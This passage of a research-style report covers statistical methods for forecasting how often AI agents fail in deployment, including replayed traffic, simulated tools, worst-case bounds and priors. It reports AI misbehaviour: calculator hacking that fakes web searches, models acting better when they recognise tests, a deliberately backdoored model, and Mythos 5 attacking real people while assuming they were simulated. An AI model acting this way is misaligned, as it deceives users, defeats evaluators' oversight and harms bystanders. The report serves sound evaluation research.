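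Williams and colleagues place more weight on categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation had a smaller error than the previous rates in 8 of these 11 categories, but in only 3 of the other 9. Selecting categories by how much they changed puts the previous rates at a disadvantage, because using them as a forecast gives an error equal to the change. Developers don't know before release which categories will change, so they would have to rely on the simulation for all of them.

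### Calculator hacking and the two sources of error

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so the simulation forecast a large fall, but the rate tripled.

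To find out why forecasts failed, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 in the simulation on conversations from its own deployment. Write r(5.4→5.2) for GPT-5.4's simulated failure rate on GPT-5.2's conversations, r(5.4→5.4) for its simulated rate on its own, and r(5.4) for its real production rate. The error of the forecast is then a product of two ratios:

r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)]

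The first ratio compares failure rates from the same model and simulation on different conversations, so it measures the effect of a shift in traffic. The second compares a simulated rate with a real one on conversations from the same deployment, so it measures the mismatch between the simulated and real environments.

Environment mismatch caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the mismatch must account for a factor of at least eight in calculator hacking. The researchers suspect that they sampled replies with software that differed from the production system's, and say they have since fixed this.

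Reweighting can correct only for the shift in traffic. Even with GPT-5.4's exact deployment mix, the forecast for calculator hacking would have been at least eight times too low. The developer can find such an error only by running the same agent on comparable tasks in both environments.

The small effect of traffic in this study may not hold for other releases. All four models served the same chat product, whereas a new payments feature would bring tasks that old logs do not contain. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show robustness to a sudden change in what a model can do. They also suspect that the most recent conversations would have given better forecasts than the longer periods they used, because traffic drifts even while one model is in service.

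OpenAI says simulation also cannot be expected to measure failures that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. However, the researchers' automated search for new kinds of failure would have found calculator hacking in simulated replies before GPT-5.1's release. Calculator hacking was the only new misalignment they know of in the traffic they studied, so this result is limited evidence of how sensitive the search is.

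### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside evaluators cannot replay private logs, so Williams and colleagues tested whether WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, could be used instead. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write new final replies to 100,000 WildChat conversations. The resulting forecasts of failure rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when the conversations came from recent OpenAI traffic. The WildChat results correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time.

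Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models. Within each category, they ranked the models by WildChat rate and by production rate. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.57. About 95% of the forecast rates were within a factor of 11 of the production rate. That is accurate enough to distinguish common failures from very rare ones, but not to decide whether a rate is acceptable.

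Forecast errors for the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll consider most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work, were about 37 times as large as for the other categories. This is not surprising, because WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024 and two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages. Someone evaluating an agent could replay agent sessions from a collection such as SWE-chat, but would have to check those forecasts against production rates too.

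Outsiders usually cannot read a model's full reasoning either. In the study by Williams and colleagues, the average error rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1 when the grader for the misalignment categories could not see the reasoning, though the difference was not statistically significant. Sheahan and Carroll found that errors grew most for forecasts of concealed uncertainty, where they were about three times as large. A grader can hardly tell from the final answer alone that a model hid its doubts.

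Sheahan and Carroll also ranked 11 models from several companies by the problems found in their WildChat replies. The ranking almost perfectly matched the one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates conversations meant to provoke serious misbehaviour, with a rank correlation of 0.97. Both methods may measure some general quality that makes a model safer everywhere. Sheahan and Carroll also consider a more cautious explanation, that ordinary mistakes determine Petri's overall scores as well. Under either explanation, adversarial tests can rank models usefully even if they can't provide a usable estimate of failure rates in production.

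### Simulating an agent's tools

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat, because one task can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files and online services. Recreating all of them exactly is often impossible. Giving an unreleased agent access to live systems could cause the damage the developer wants to forecast.

Williams and colleagues therefore used a second language model to simulate the tools' responses. They used about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with Codex, all from tasks for which the researchers had the complete code. To make the simulated responses realistic, they gave this model access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of online services.

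A judge based on GPT-5.4 then saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one in only 11.6% of cases without the additional resources and in 49.5% with all of them, almost exactly the 50% expected from random guessing.

That is a large improvement, but the tool simulator was also GPT-5.4, and a stronger judge might detect more differences. Even records that look equally real could come from processes with different failure rates. A more direct check compared GPT-5.4's failure rates in the simulation with its real rates in employees' work, and they agreed roughly within the margin of error. The original session is less useful to the simulator when a new agent takes a different route, so the simulation may be least accurate where the agent's behaviour has changed most.

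The team also forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories of coding work. It did not report GPT-5.5's rates in real use, so these forecasts remain unchecked. Limited release can reveal behaviour that such forecasts miss. OpenAI reports that its existing evaluations had failed to catch unwanted behaviour in a model built to work alone for very long periods. Staff noticed it during monitored internal use, paused access and built new tests from what they had seen.

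### Evaluation awareness

Models rarely recognize replayed conversations as tests, which is another advantage over written tests. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is probably being tested. Williams and colleagues measured it for GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether a record came from a test or from real use. They also searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for metagaming, which OpenAI defines as reasoning about feedback or oversight from outside the scenario's story.

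| Source of the records | Classified as a test when asked | Stated awareness of an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Skill tests | 98.9% to 100% | 0% | 0.8% to 29.1% |

The first column shows whether a model can recognize a test when asked, not whether it was thinking about tests while it worked. The classifier relied mostly on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions. It recognized 99.9% of the records from AIME, a mathematics competition, as tests, but the model's own reasoning contained metagaming in only 1.5% of them.

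A model's statements about being evaluated can greatly understate how often it recognizes evaluations. Citing tests by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified evaluations less often (72%) but mentioned them more often (11%).

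Family weights do little to correct for recognizability, because it hardly varies between the tested families. Suppose that in the worked example the agent recognizes every test scenario but only 5% of real tasks. The test then measures failure rates only for recognized tasks, while 95% of the traffic is unrecognized. If the agent fails three times as often when it does not recognize a test, the tested families contribute 1.09 percentage points to the deployment failure rate instead of 0.375. If it fails half as often, they contribute 0.20 points. A developer cannot tell these cases apart by reweighting the families, because the test results are identical in both.

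To estimate how recognizing a test affects the agent's behavior, the developer needs some scenarios that the agent does not recognize as tests, or an experiment that changes recognition while keeping the task the same. It isn't enough to compare runs in which the agent mentions being tested with runs in which it does not, because the agent may have recognized the test in many of the latter without saying so.

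Reading the agent's reasoning may also become less useful. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that let evaluators monitor AI systems are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reports that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

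### Non-identifiability arguments

Two arguments from early 2026 concern what a developer can't learn from tests alone. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, considers an agent that can respond to signs that it is being tested. The theorem assumes that the evaluator sees behaviour in only a limited set of situations, that the possible agents include some that respond to such signs, and that at least two of these agents behave identically in the test but differently elsewhere. Under these assumptions, no test result can tell those two agents apart.

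The third assumption already contains most of the conclusion. The theorem resembles Kaur's point that a test without failures places no limit on the deployment failure rate unless something links test inputs to real ones. It adds that a larger test may not help, because if the agent also recognizes the new scenarios as tests, they provide no evidence about its behaviour when it doesn't recognize a test. Santos-Grueiro also trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when its instructions contained explicit signs of evaluation and to behave differently without them. This shows such agents are possible, but not that developers are producing them by accident.

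Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, derives a limit on how far the two failure rates can differ:

|test failure rate − deployment failure rate| ≤ √(2I)

Here *I* is the mutual information, in nats, between what the agent observes and whether it is in a test. It is zero if the observations reveal nothing about whether the agent is in a test. If tests and real tasks are equally common and the observations always reveal which is which, *I* is 0.69 and the limit is above 100%, so it excludes nothing.

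The GPT-5.2 figures show how hard it would be to make this limit useful. A classifier that flags 99% of tests and 5.4% of production records extracts about 0.56 units of information, so the limit is still above 100%. With deployment simulation, the difference between 5.1% and 5.4% corresponds to about 0.00002 units and a limit of roughly 0.6 percentage points. This is still larger than GPT-5.4's observed failure rate in any of the 20 categories. It is also not a true limit, because one classifier may miss cues that the model itself detects. Close agreement in recognition rates is therefore encouraging, but it can't establish that a rare failure is equally rare in both settings.

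In May 2026, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues made an argument that does not depend on recognition in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*. They write deployed behaviour as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model, S the surrounding software and instructions, and C the context, including the users and any human oversight. Testing M with one choice of S and C cannot determine B for another. In their example, a medical assistant answers a question about drug interactions directly, while the same model in different software first asks about the patient's other medicines.

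Another experiment, with three models and four sets of surrounding instructions, produced 180 conversations. Instructions to help users verify answers raised one model to the top of the scale and had no measurable effect on another. A developer therefore can't measure the effect of new instructions on one model and apply the same correction to the next. The forecasting error for calculator hacking shows how large the effect of the surroundings can be, since the model was the same in the simulation and in production.

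### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A defender of ordinary tests can reply that recognizing a test need not change what an agent does. People who know they are taking a driving test often still drive much as they usually do. The non-identifiability arguments show only that behavior in tests and in deployment could differ, so whether the difference matters is an empirical question.

Some evidence suggests that models behave better when they think they are being tested, which is the difference developers fear most. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that removing models' awareness of being evaluated increased covert harmful behaviour, and that adding awareness reduced it. Because these interventions changed awareness directly, they are better evidence that it affects behaviour than a correlation would be. A developer who relied on the original tests would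 underestimate how often the models misbehave when they do not suspect a test.

Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, published on November 3. The study compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations from Codex logs. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models stated that they were being evaluated in 57% to 84% of test runs and 5% to 24% of real ones.

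Hsu and Arnesen suggest that a model's guess about the purpose of the test matters more than whether it recognizes the test. Models succeeded in 61.3% of runs when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material. In the second case, they may have mistaken the warnings for part of an attack. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the guess, because the guesses were not randomly assigned and the tests were only approximately matched to real cases.

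If both findings hold, the correction for recognition can have either sign, depending on the test and on what the agent believes the test measures, so a developer can't estimate it once and apply it to every family. The test scores were still of some use, because models that did better on the test also tended to do better in production, according to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026). The same post warns that inconsistent tool responses can also reveal that a deployment is simulated, so developers will have to make simulations more realistic as models improve.

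A developer should not dismiss a failure because the agent said it was in a test. In July 2026, during a UK AISI cybersecurity evaluation, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that real people would be harmed.

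During real deployment, some models state that they are in a simulation. The researchers recommend treating harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the agent's reasoning mentions a simulation. Excluding such runs from a failure rate would therefore be a mistake, because an agent that wrongly believes it is in a simulation could cause the same harm in real use.

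## Testing the assumptions and bounding the remaining error

Production data arrive too late to inform the decision to release an agent. Before release, a developer can check some of the assumptions behind a reweighted failure rate and work out how wrong the others would have to be to change the decision. After release, a small random sample of real tasks can replace several of these assumptions.

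### Listing the assumptions

*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez et al., 2026) recommends writing down each assumption. The paper reanalyses a randomized trial in which patients used language models to identify medical conditions. When doctors wrote complete descriptions, the models were right 95% of the time. Accuracy fell to 83% when patients wrote the questions, to 64% when the conversation took several turns, and to 34% in the trial itself.

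Raman and colleagues attribute 31 points of this fall to "task assumptions" about the conversations, which a better benchmark could remove. They attribute the other 30 to "outcome assumptions", such as the assumption that people follow the model's advice. Only data on people's decisions can test these. The 30 points are the remainder, so they include any cause the researchers didn't list.

Under one proposal, a benchmark's designers publish a "BenchmarkCard" with factual answers to questions such as who wrote the examples and whether the model's output counts as the final decision. Anyone planning to use the model then marks which answers hold in their own setting. A similar list for the worked example could look like this.

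| Assumption | What could test it |
|---|---|
| The tested families' log-odds come from one normal population | Existing test results |
| Test scenarios fail as often as real tasks in the same family | Scenarios built from real tasks |
| The traffic shares are correct | Human checks of classified logs |
| Payments resemble the tested families | Trials of payments |
| The graded action causes harm in real use | Records of what users and reviewers did next |

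### Checks that need only the test results

A posterior predictive check takes the least work, because it reuses a model that the developer has already fitted. The developer simulates many new sets of test results from the model and looks for features of the real results that the simulations rarely reproduce. If all families shared the pooled failure rate of 5%, nearly all simulated families would have between 4 and 17 failures in 200 trials. The real results include one family with 24 failures and one with none, so the check rejects complete pooling.

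The check can also expose a prior that pools too strongly. With a centre of 5% and a spread of 0.3, the estimated failure rate for routine code edits was 3.0%, and the chance of 200 clean trials at that rate is only about 0.2%. With a spread of 1, the estimate was 0.9%, and the chance is about 16%. But the check is lenient, because it compares each family's results with an estimate partly based on those same results.

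Leaving out one family at a time avoids this double use of the data. The developer fits the model to the other families, forecasts the one left out, and repeats this for every family. The usual score is

Σⱼ log p(yⱼ | y₋ⱼ)

where yⱼ is the result for family j and y₋ⱼ stands for the results of all the other families. A higher score means that the model gave the actual results a higher probability. The following forecasts use the same rough method as the earlier forecast for payments.

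| Family left out | Observed failure rate | 80% forecast from the other three |
|---|---|---|
| A: ambiguous file clean-up | 3% | 0.03% to 71% |
| B: credentials within reach | 5% | 0.03% to 64% |
| C: strong goal conflict | 12% | 0.05% to 36% |
| D: routine code edits | 0% | 1.2% to 24% |

Only the result for routine code edits falls outside its interval, and one miss in four is about what 80% intervals should produce. The other three intervals are so wide that almost any result would have fallen inside them.

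The scores are more useful for comparing models. When routine code edits are left out, partial pooling gives a probability of about 5% to all 200 of their trials succeeding, which is a log score of −3.0. Complete pooling uses the other families' combined failure rate of 6.7% and gives a probability of about one in a million, a log score of −13.8.

Software shortcuts for this check can fail, as Riha, Jedhoff and colleagues (2026) show in *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation*. Some programs avoid refitting by reweighting simulations from the model fitted to all the data. The standard versions keep parameter values for the left-out family that already reflect its results. Averaging instead over the values the family could have had, given only the population, made the shortcuts much more reliable. With four families, the developer can refit the model four times, but a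 crude simulation can still be inaccurate if the left-out family is an outlier, because few simulated values land near its results.

Each family also supplies only one joint score, as *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison* (2020) points out, so four families can distinguish models only if they perform very differently. For data collected over time, the same paper suggests forecasting later observations from earlier ones. A developer who has added families over several years could forecast each new family from the older ones, which is closer to the problem payments pose.

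A suite could pass both checks and still differ greatly from deployment. If the log-odds of failure in family j are θⱼ on test scenarios and θⱼ + δⱼ on real tasks, the probability of the test results depends on θⱼ but not on δⱼ. The results therefore can't be evidence for one value of δⱼ over another, however many trials the developer runs. The split-half correlations on MMLU have the same limitation.

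### Comparing hand-written scenarios with real tasks

To estimate δⱼ, the developer can build scenarios from real tasks in the family, recreate their starting states without the private data, and run the agent on both these and the hand-written scenarios. This takes more work because someone has to reconstruct each environment. Suppose the agent fails 24 of 200 hand-written goal-conflict scenarios and 6 of 200 built from traffic. The odds of failure are then 4.4 times as high on the hand-written scenarios, with a 95% interval from 1.8 to 11. That is good evidence that the hand-written goal-conflict scenarios are harder than the ones that arise in real use.

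Unfortunately, the comparison is most reliable where corrections change the estimated deployment failure rate least. Correcting the failure rate for goal conflict lowers its contribution to the total from 0.06 to 0.015 percentage points. Suppose the agent also fails 2 of 200 routine code edits from traffic but none of the 200 hand-written ones. Using the rate from traffic would add 0.8 points to the total. But if both sets had the same failure rate, two failures among the 400 trials would fall in the same set about half the time. Reliably distinguishing a rate of 0.5% from one of 1% takes roughly 4,700 trials in each set.

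Raman and colleagues say that testing task assumptions requires only a few samples from deployment. A few samples may be enough to see that real requests are longer or vaguer than test prompts, but they are far too few to compare rare failures. Scenarios built from traffic are still simulations, so they can miss failures that depend on the production software, as OpenAI's forecast for calculator hacking did.

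### How large a shift would change the decision

If the developer cannot estimate δⱼ well, they can still vary it and see when the decision changes. Suppose the developer will release the agent only if its deployment failure rate is below 1%. With the raw rates, the tested families contribute 0.375 percentage points, which leaves 0.625 for payments. Since payments make up 10% of traffic, the agent would have to fail on 6.25% of them to reach the limit. With the partially pooled rates, the tested families contribute 0.75 percentage points, and the agent would reach the limit by failing on 2.5% of payments.

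The payment failure rate could plausibly exceed either tipping point. The earlier forecast for payments, which has an 80% interval from 0.1% to 38%, implies about a 34% chance that payments fail more than 6.25% of the time and a 51% chance that they fail more than 2.5% of the time.

The developer can find tipping points for the tested families in the same way. A shift in log-odds has no effect on a raw rate of zero, so the calculation has to use the pooled rates. The table uses an assumed failure rate of 1% for payments and shifts one family at a time.

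| Family | Pooled rate | Rate at which the total reaches 1% | Shift in log-odds | Increase in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ambiguous file clean-up | 3.2% | 5.1% | 0.48 | 1.6 times |
| B: credentials within reach | 5.0% | 15% | 1.21 | 3.4 times |
| C: strong goal conflict | 11.4% | 41% | 1.70 | 5.5 times |
| D: routine code edits | 0.45% | 0.64% | 0.35 | 1.4 times |

If all four families shift together, a log-odds shift of 0.19 is enough to exceed the limit, and that multiplies the odds by only about 1.2. OpenAI's forecasts from replayed conversations were typically off by a factor of 1.5, even though those conversations resembled real use much more closely than hand-written scenarios do. A developer with these results could not be confident of meeting the limit.

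The shifts probably differ in direction, because real tasks in families A to C are likely to be safer than the test scenarios, while real code edits may well be messier than the test versions. If the log-odds fall by 2 in families A to C and rise by 1 for routine edits, the total for the tested families is 1.04%, which is above the limit before counting any payments. The most useful additional tests are therefore those of payments and realistic code edits.

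### Worst-case bounds

The developer may not want to assume anything about payments. The failure rate on payments must lie between 0% and 100%, so they contribute between 0 and 10 percentage points to the deployment failure rate. The tested families contribute another 0.375 points, so the deployment failure rate lies between 0.375% and 10.375%.

Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, give the general form. If a share u of the population is unobserved and the observed part has mean m, the overall mean lies between

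m(1 − u) and m(1 − u) + u

The width equals the unobserved share. Here m is 0.417%, the failure rate within the tested 90% of traffic, and u is 10%.

These bounds treat the tested rates as exact. If the true failure rate for routine code edits were 1.5%, the upper limit from their trials, the upper bound would be about 11.6%. The bounds also assume that, in families A to D, the agent fails as often on test scenarios as on real tasks. Without that assumption, all of the traffic is effectively unobserved, and the bounds are 0% and 100%.

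Economists call a quantity partially identified if the data and assumptions narrow it to a range but would not give a single value even with an unlimited sample. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, contrasts this with sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows. In the worked example, more trials of code edits would reduce the sampling error but leave the 10-point gap unchanged. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) makes the same distinction and notes that only a different and better kind of data can narrow such a gap. Narrowing the gap in the worked example would therefore require trials of payments.

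Stronger assumptions give narrower bounds.

| Assumption about payments | Deployment failure rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.375% to 10.375% |
| They fail no more often than goal conflict (12%) | 0.375% to 1.575% |
| They fail no more often than the pooled rate (5%) | 0.375% to 0.875% |
| They fail as often as the other traffic on average | 0.417% |

The last row corresponds to the assumption that data are missing at random. Manski criticizes the routine use of that assumption, and his "law of decreasing credibility" holds that conclusions become less credible as their assumptions become stronger. A developer who claims to meet the 1% limit is relying on an untested assumption like the one in the third row.

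Worst-case bounds are often criticized as too wide to use, and the objection has some force. Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey suggested a similar worst-case analysis for surveys in 1954, but Manski reports that Cochran later considered the resulting values too large to be useful. According to Dominitz and Manski, recent US election polls often have response rates below 2%, so worst-case bounds on a candidate's support would be at least 98 points wide.

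The developer could initially restrict payments to 0.5% of traffic. If the tested rates are right, the agent's failure rate would then be at most about 0.9%, which is below the limit, even if every payment failed.

### A random sample of real tasks

The developer can avoid most of these assumptions by running the agent on a random sample of real tasks. If it completes 598 of them without a failure, the overall failure rate is below 0.5% at 95% confidence, because 0.995⁵⁹⁸ is just under 5%. For the 1% limit, 299 tasks without a failure are enough. The calculation doesn't depend on scenario families, traffic shares or a prior. About 60 of the 598 tasks would be payments. By comparison, the 800 test trials gave an upper limit of about 1.6 percentage points for the tested families alone.

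Even a fairly safe agent will often fail at least once during testing. If its true failure rate is 0.25%, half the bound, it has only a 22% chance of completing 598 tasks without a failure. Repeatedly sampling until a run has no failures selects results by their outcome, so the developer should fix the sample size and the rule for handling failures beforehand.

The agent can also do real damage while the developer collects the sample. At a failure rate of 0.5%, the developer should expect about three harmful actions in 598 tasks. A person could approve each action before it takes effect, but the developer would need to count every harmful action the agent attempted, including those that were blocked. Replaying the tasks in a simulated environment is safer still, but it brings back the mismatch between simulation and production.

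If the grader catches only 80% of failures, the upper bound on the true failure rate from 598 tasks with no recorded failures rises to about 0.63%, and the developer needs 748 such tasks to bring it back to 0.5%. A sample of this size will also miss very rare failures, such as deleting a production database, so the developer still needs stress tests and technical safeguards for those.

The bound also applies only to the traffic the developer sampled from, and it is too low if a few customers send most of the tasks.

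### Discounting test data

A developer who has both test results and some production data may not want to discard either. A power prior combines them by raising the likelihood of the older or less relevant data to a power a between 0 and 1:

posterior ∝ L(p | production) · L(p | tests)ᵃ · π₀(p)

where L is the likelihood, p the failure rate and π₀ the prior before any data. Setting a to 0 ignores the tests, and setting it to 1 counts each test trial as much as a real task. Chen, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *From priors to performance*, a review of such methods for clinical trials, give the approximate effective sample size as a times the number of older observations. With a = 0.1, 200 test trials count as about 20.

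Suppose the agent failed 6 of the 200 test scenarios and then 1 of 500 real clean-up tasks. With a uniform prior, the estimated failure rate is 1.1% with the tests at full weight, 0.5% with a = 0.1, and 0.4% without the tests. Discounting reduces the test data's influence but doesn't correct their bias. If the developer selected the scenarios because they made the agent fail, the tests pull the estimate upwards at any weight above zero.

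Chen and colleagues also describe a separate power, or weight, for each source. A developer could give scenarios built from traffic a higher weight than hand-written ones, and last year's production data one in between. *Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data* (2026) describes a version that estimates the sources' weights together, using a shared distribution.

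*Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (Pawel, Aust and colleagues, 2022) shows that a weight estimated from the data may not approach 1, even when the two data sets agree perfectly and are arbitrarily large. If every weight is equally likely beforehand, the mean weight rises from 0.5 to at most 0.6, while disagreement can push the weight towards zero. This is because the data contain only one comparison between sources, and more observations within each source cannot show how much sources usually differ. A fixed weight, reported with results for several alternatives, is therefore easier to defend than an estimated one.

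Drug regulators already deal with this kind of borrowing. In the US, the FDA has issued draft guidance on Bayesian trials that covers the use of earlier studies and real-world evidence. According to *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026), the FDA expects sponsors to justify their priors in a principled way and to include safeguards on borrowing.

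### Learning from past gaps

A developer who has released several agents can compare each one's forecast with its later production rate and use the differences to correct the next forecast. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (Tan and Zrnic, June 2026) presents a method for this. The paper is about synthetic data, such as survey answers from a language model, but the argument applies to any proxy for a quantity that is hard to measure.

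For each of T past cases, the analyst calculates the gap between the truth and the proxy. The method assumes that the new case is exchangeable with the past ones, so its gap is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all T + 1 gaps. If the proxy has an interval from L to U, the interval for the truth is

[L + Δ_low, U + Δ_high]

where Δ_low and Δ_high are a low and a high value from the ranked past gaps, after allowing for sampling error in each. The interval can move as well as widen, so it corrects a proxy that is consistently too high.

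Tan and Zrnic tested the method on 73 language models from Arena, where people choose between two models' answers. The truth was how often people preferred a model, and the proxy was an automated grader's prediction of this. Intervals that treated the grader's votes as human votes contained the true figure for only 19% of models. The corrected intervals, which had a coverage target of 90%, contained the true figure for all 73 models and had a median width of 6.7 percentage points. However, the correction for each model was calibrated on all the others, including later ones, whereas a developer has only earlier releases. A survey experiment in the same paper is closer to a developer's situation because it used gaps from 2016 to correct simulated answers for 2020. The corrected intervals contained the true average in 97% of cases and the uncorrected ones in 3%.

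The main obstacle for agent developers is the number of past releases they need. The minimum number of groups for a distribution-free forecast applies here too, so a finite interval requires at least 19 past releases for an error probability of 10%, and 39 for 5%. With the same number of releases, an upper limit alone has half the error probability, so 19 releases would support a 95% limit.

Across three OpenAI releases, the ratio of test odds to production odds for hateful content fell from about 1,200 to 120. If the next model is exchangeable with these three, its ratio has a 50% chance of falling within that range, before allowing for sampling error. An upper limit on its production failure rate based on these three releases would hold with a probability of only 75%.

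It is also doubtful that the releases are exchangeable. The ratio fell with each release, but three exchangeable ratios would fall in that order one time in six, so this is weak evidence of a trend. Training on material close to the tests is a plausible cause, however, and if it continues, the next ratio will probably be below 120. The gaps would be comparable only if the developer kept the test suite, grader and software stable across releases and avoided training on the tests.

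One change to the software or the training can affect every failure category in a release at once, so treating each combination of release and category as a separate case would give many more gaps without solving the problem.

Tan and Zrnic allow for imperfect exchangeability. Their guarantee weakens by an amount that depends on how much the joint distribution of the gaps changes when the new case swaps places with an old one. Developers can't observe that amount, but they can reduce it by giving more weight to similar cases. Such weighting quickly becomes impractical with few releases. If each release counts half as much as the one after it, the past releases together never count more than twice as much as the new one, so developers can get a finite interval only by accepting an error probability of at least two thirds.

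The guarantee also holds only on average over cases, not for a particular release with unusual features, such as the first agent that can send payments. For failure rates around 1%, a few hundred random tasks from the new release are probably more informative than the gaps from three old releases.
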